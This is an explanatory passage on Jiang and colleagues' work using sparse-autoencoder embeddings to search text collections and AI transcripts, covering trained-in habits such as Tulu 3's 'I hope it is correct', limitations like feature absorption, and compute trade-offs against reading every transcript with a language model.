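The methods so far help users who know what they are looking for. SAE embeddings can also reveal unexpected connections between features, including ones a model may have learned from its training data. Jiang and colleagues measure how often two features occur in the same text, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / −log P(i, j)

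Here P(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and P(i, j) is the share with both i and j. NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The 61,521 labelled features form about 1.9 billion pairs, and many of those with the highest NPMI are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". The researchers therefore keep only the high-NPMI pairs whose labels have little in common.

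The researchers tested this by adding small sets of unusual texts, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to a larger collection. The SAE method found the added connections, but the researchers knew which pairs to look for. An ordinary user would have to pick them out of a longer list. A language model given the collection in ten batches of 1,000 texts was less reliable. When 1% of the texts combined baseball rules with slang, it detected the pattern in all ten batches, but it detected the Croatian emojis in only one.

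On the Pile, the method found that question-and-answer features often occur with software features, and biographical features with category labels. The first pattern came from discussions in the style of Stack Exchange and the second from Wikipedia, so the method had found traces of the texts' sources without any source labels. An analyst could use such a result to decide which features to label and erase before running a search.

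The most practical example comes from the prompts and responses used to train Tulu 3, a language model. In a sample of 10,000 prompt-response pairs, Jiang and colleagues found that features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt correlated with features for "hope" in the response. The matching examples were maths problems whose answers included the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model that looked for correlations in the same sample proposed 100 hypotheses, but none described this pattern.

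The researchers then tested whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit. They compared examples with and without the sentence, identified five prompt features that might trigger it, and wrote new prompts that varied those features. Tulu 3 used the sentence when a maths problem had several parts and involved a character. The same combination sometimes triggered it in coding problems, where a maths convention makes less sense. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was trained from the same base model, never used the sentence.

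The sentence came from a formatting instruction for the model that generated the training data, and it's unclear whether Tulu's developers wanted their model to learn it. The sentence is harmless, but the same kind of search for correlations could find a harmful habit. The follow-up test was essential because a correlation in training data doesn't show that the model has learned it.

### Where SAE embeddings fail

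Filtering features by label works only if the labels are accurate. A label based on ten examples may describe those examples well but fail on other texts. When Jiang and colleagues relabelled all the features using chat data and text from the Pile, retrieval improved on similar collections. Analysts can check the labels by reading a sample of the texts that activate each chosen feature, especially the features with the most weight.

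A search can miss relevant transcripts even when its features are labeled correctly. One cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the text the general one should cover. This happens because an SAE is trained to use as few features as possible. For example, a feature for medical disclaimers might activate on "consult your doctor" while the general hedging feature stays at zero, so filtering for hedging alone would miss many medical answers. Including several related features reduces this risk but can also make the search match on topic again.

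A search can only use features that the SAE has learned. Goodfire trained its SAE on chatbot conversations, and the researchers found that retrieval worked best on similar text. The correlation test failed when they repeated it with a small SAE for the Gemma 2 2B model, probably because none of that SAE's labels mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages. Larger SAEs did better, and the number of features mattered more for retrieval than the size of the reader model.

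Missing features may be the SAE method's most serious limitation for safety monitoring. Goodfire removed many harmful features, which may explain why about 4,000 of the 65,536 had no label. On the Pile, searches for sexually explicit text and for hostile language were two of the three where the SAE method trailed the baseline most. The removal may have contributed, but the paper doesn't test this. An analyst looking for harmful behaviour should check that the SAE still has features for it.

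SAE embeddings are also weak measures of general similarity, because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, not to place related texts close together. If it has many features for sadness and few for surprise, clustering may separate types of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise. On tweets labeled for sentiment and emotion, the researchers could not find a set of features that reproduced the labels. The general-purpose embeddings also failed, but models trained for those tasks succeeded.

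Running a 70-billion-parameter reader over every text takes far more compute than producing an ordinary embedding. The service the researchers used accepted only 2,048 tokens at a time, and transcripts of AI agents are often much longer. Analysts can split a transcript and take the highest value of each feature across the pieces, but the reader then loses the context from earlier pieces, and the chance of false activations grows with the transcript's length.

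### SAEs trained on retrieval embeddings

An alternative is to train the SAE on the embeddings that a search engine already uses. Jiang and colleagues cite two examples, by O'Neill and colleagues in 2024 and Kang and colleagues in 2025, that both aimed to control retrieval. *LANGSAE EDITING* similarly suppresses information about language in a multilingual model's embeddings. This approach takes much less compute because it needs only one vector per text instead of one per token, and the user can keep an existing search index.

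Its main limitation is that the SAE can separate only the information the embedding has kept. To see how much is missing, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict their Llama features from ordinary embeddings of 10,000 chatbot responses. Some features were harder to predict than others that occurred equally often, and poor labels didn't seem to explain the difference. Very general and very specific features seemed hardest to recover, which suggests that an ordinary embedding may lose information about a brief behaviour that the token-level method would preserve.

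The best type of SAE probably depends on the property being searched for. A retrieval embedding should retain language or broad topic, so an SAE trained on it can expose those features with little compute. A token-level SAE has a better chance of capturing a loop or a single skipped check. The retrieval benchmark included no SAE trained on retrieval embeddings, so it doesn't show how large the difference is.

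### Having a language model read every transcript

A language model can judge each transcript directly, without reducing it to a vector. This is flexible, but the computation grows with the number of questions. A million transcripts of 2,000 tokens each add up to 2 billion tokens, so the model must read 20 billion tokens to answer ten questions asked on different days. An SAE's reader processes the collection once, and the results can be reused for later questions.

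Jiang and colleagues measured the difference in token use when they looked for features that were more common in one collection of responses than in others. To compare many models, the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens, while two methods based only on language models used 25 to 28 million. To compare two models, the SAE method used 0.7 million and the other two used 1.3 to 1.7 million. These counts don't measure price, and much of the SAE method's work ran on a large Llama model.

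The SAE method also found larger differences on average. For example, it found that Grok 4 asked for more context far more often than any other frontier model tested. But it wasn't always more accurate. When identifying a film genre from a set of descriptions, the SAE method scored 0.75 out of 1 and a language model scored 0.90. For changes in tone, the SAE method scored 0.80 and the language model scored 0.78.

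A language model labelled the correct texts in the retrieval benchmark, so the benchmark measures how well methods that use less compute reproduce those labels. It can't show that SAEs identify properties better than a language model, because a method that used the same model to read all 10,000 texts would score almost perfectly by definition.

When a language model re-sorted the top 50 results for chatbot responses, the share of correct texts in the top ten rose from 76% to 88% for the SAE method and from 72% to 90% for the OpenAI baseline. After re-sorting, each method led on three of the six collections, so the SAE method lost much of its advantage at the top of the ranking. Some of the gain may reflect agreement between similar language models, since one re-sorted the texts and another had labelled them.
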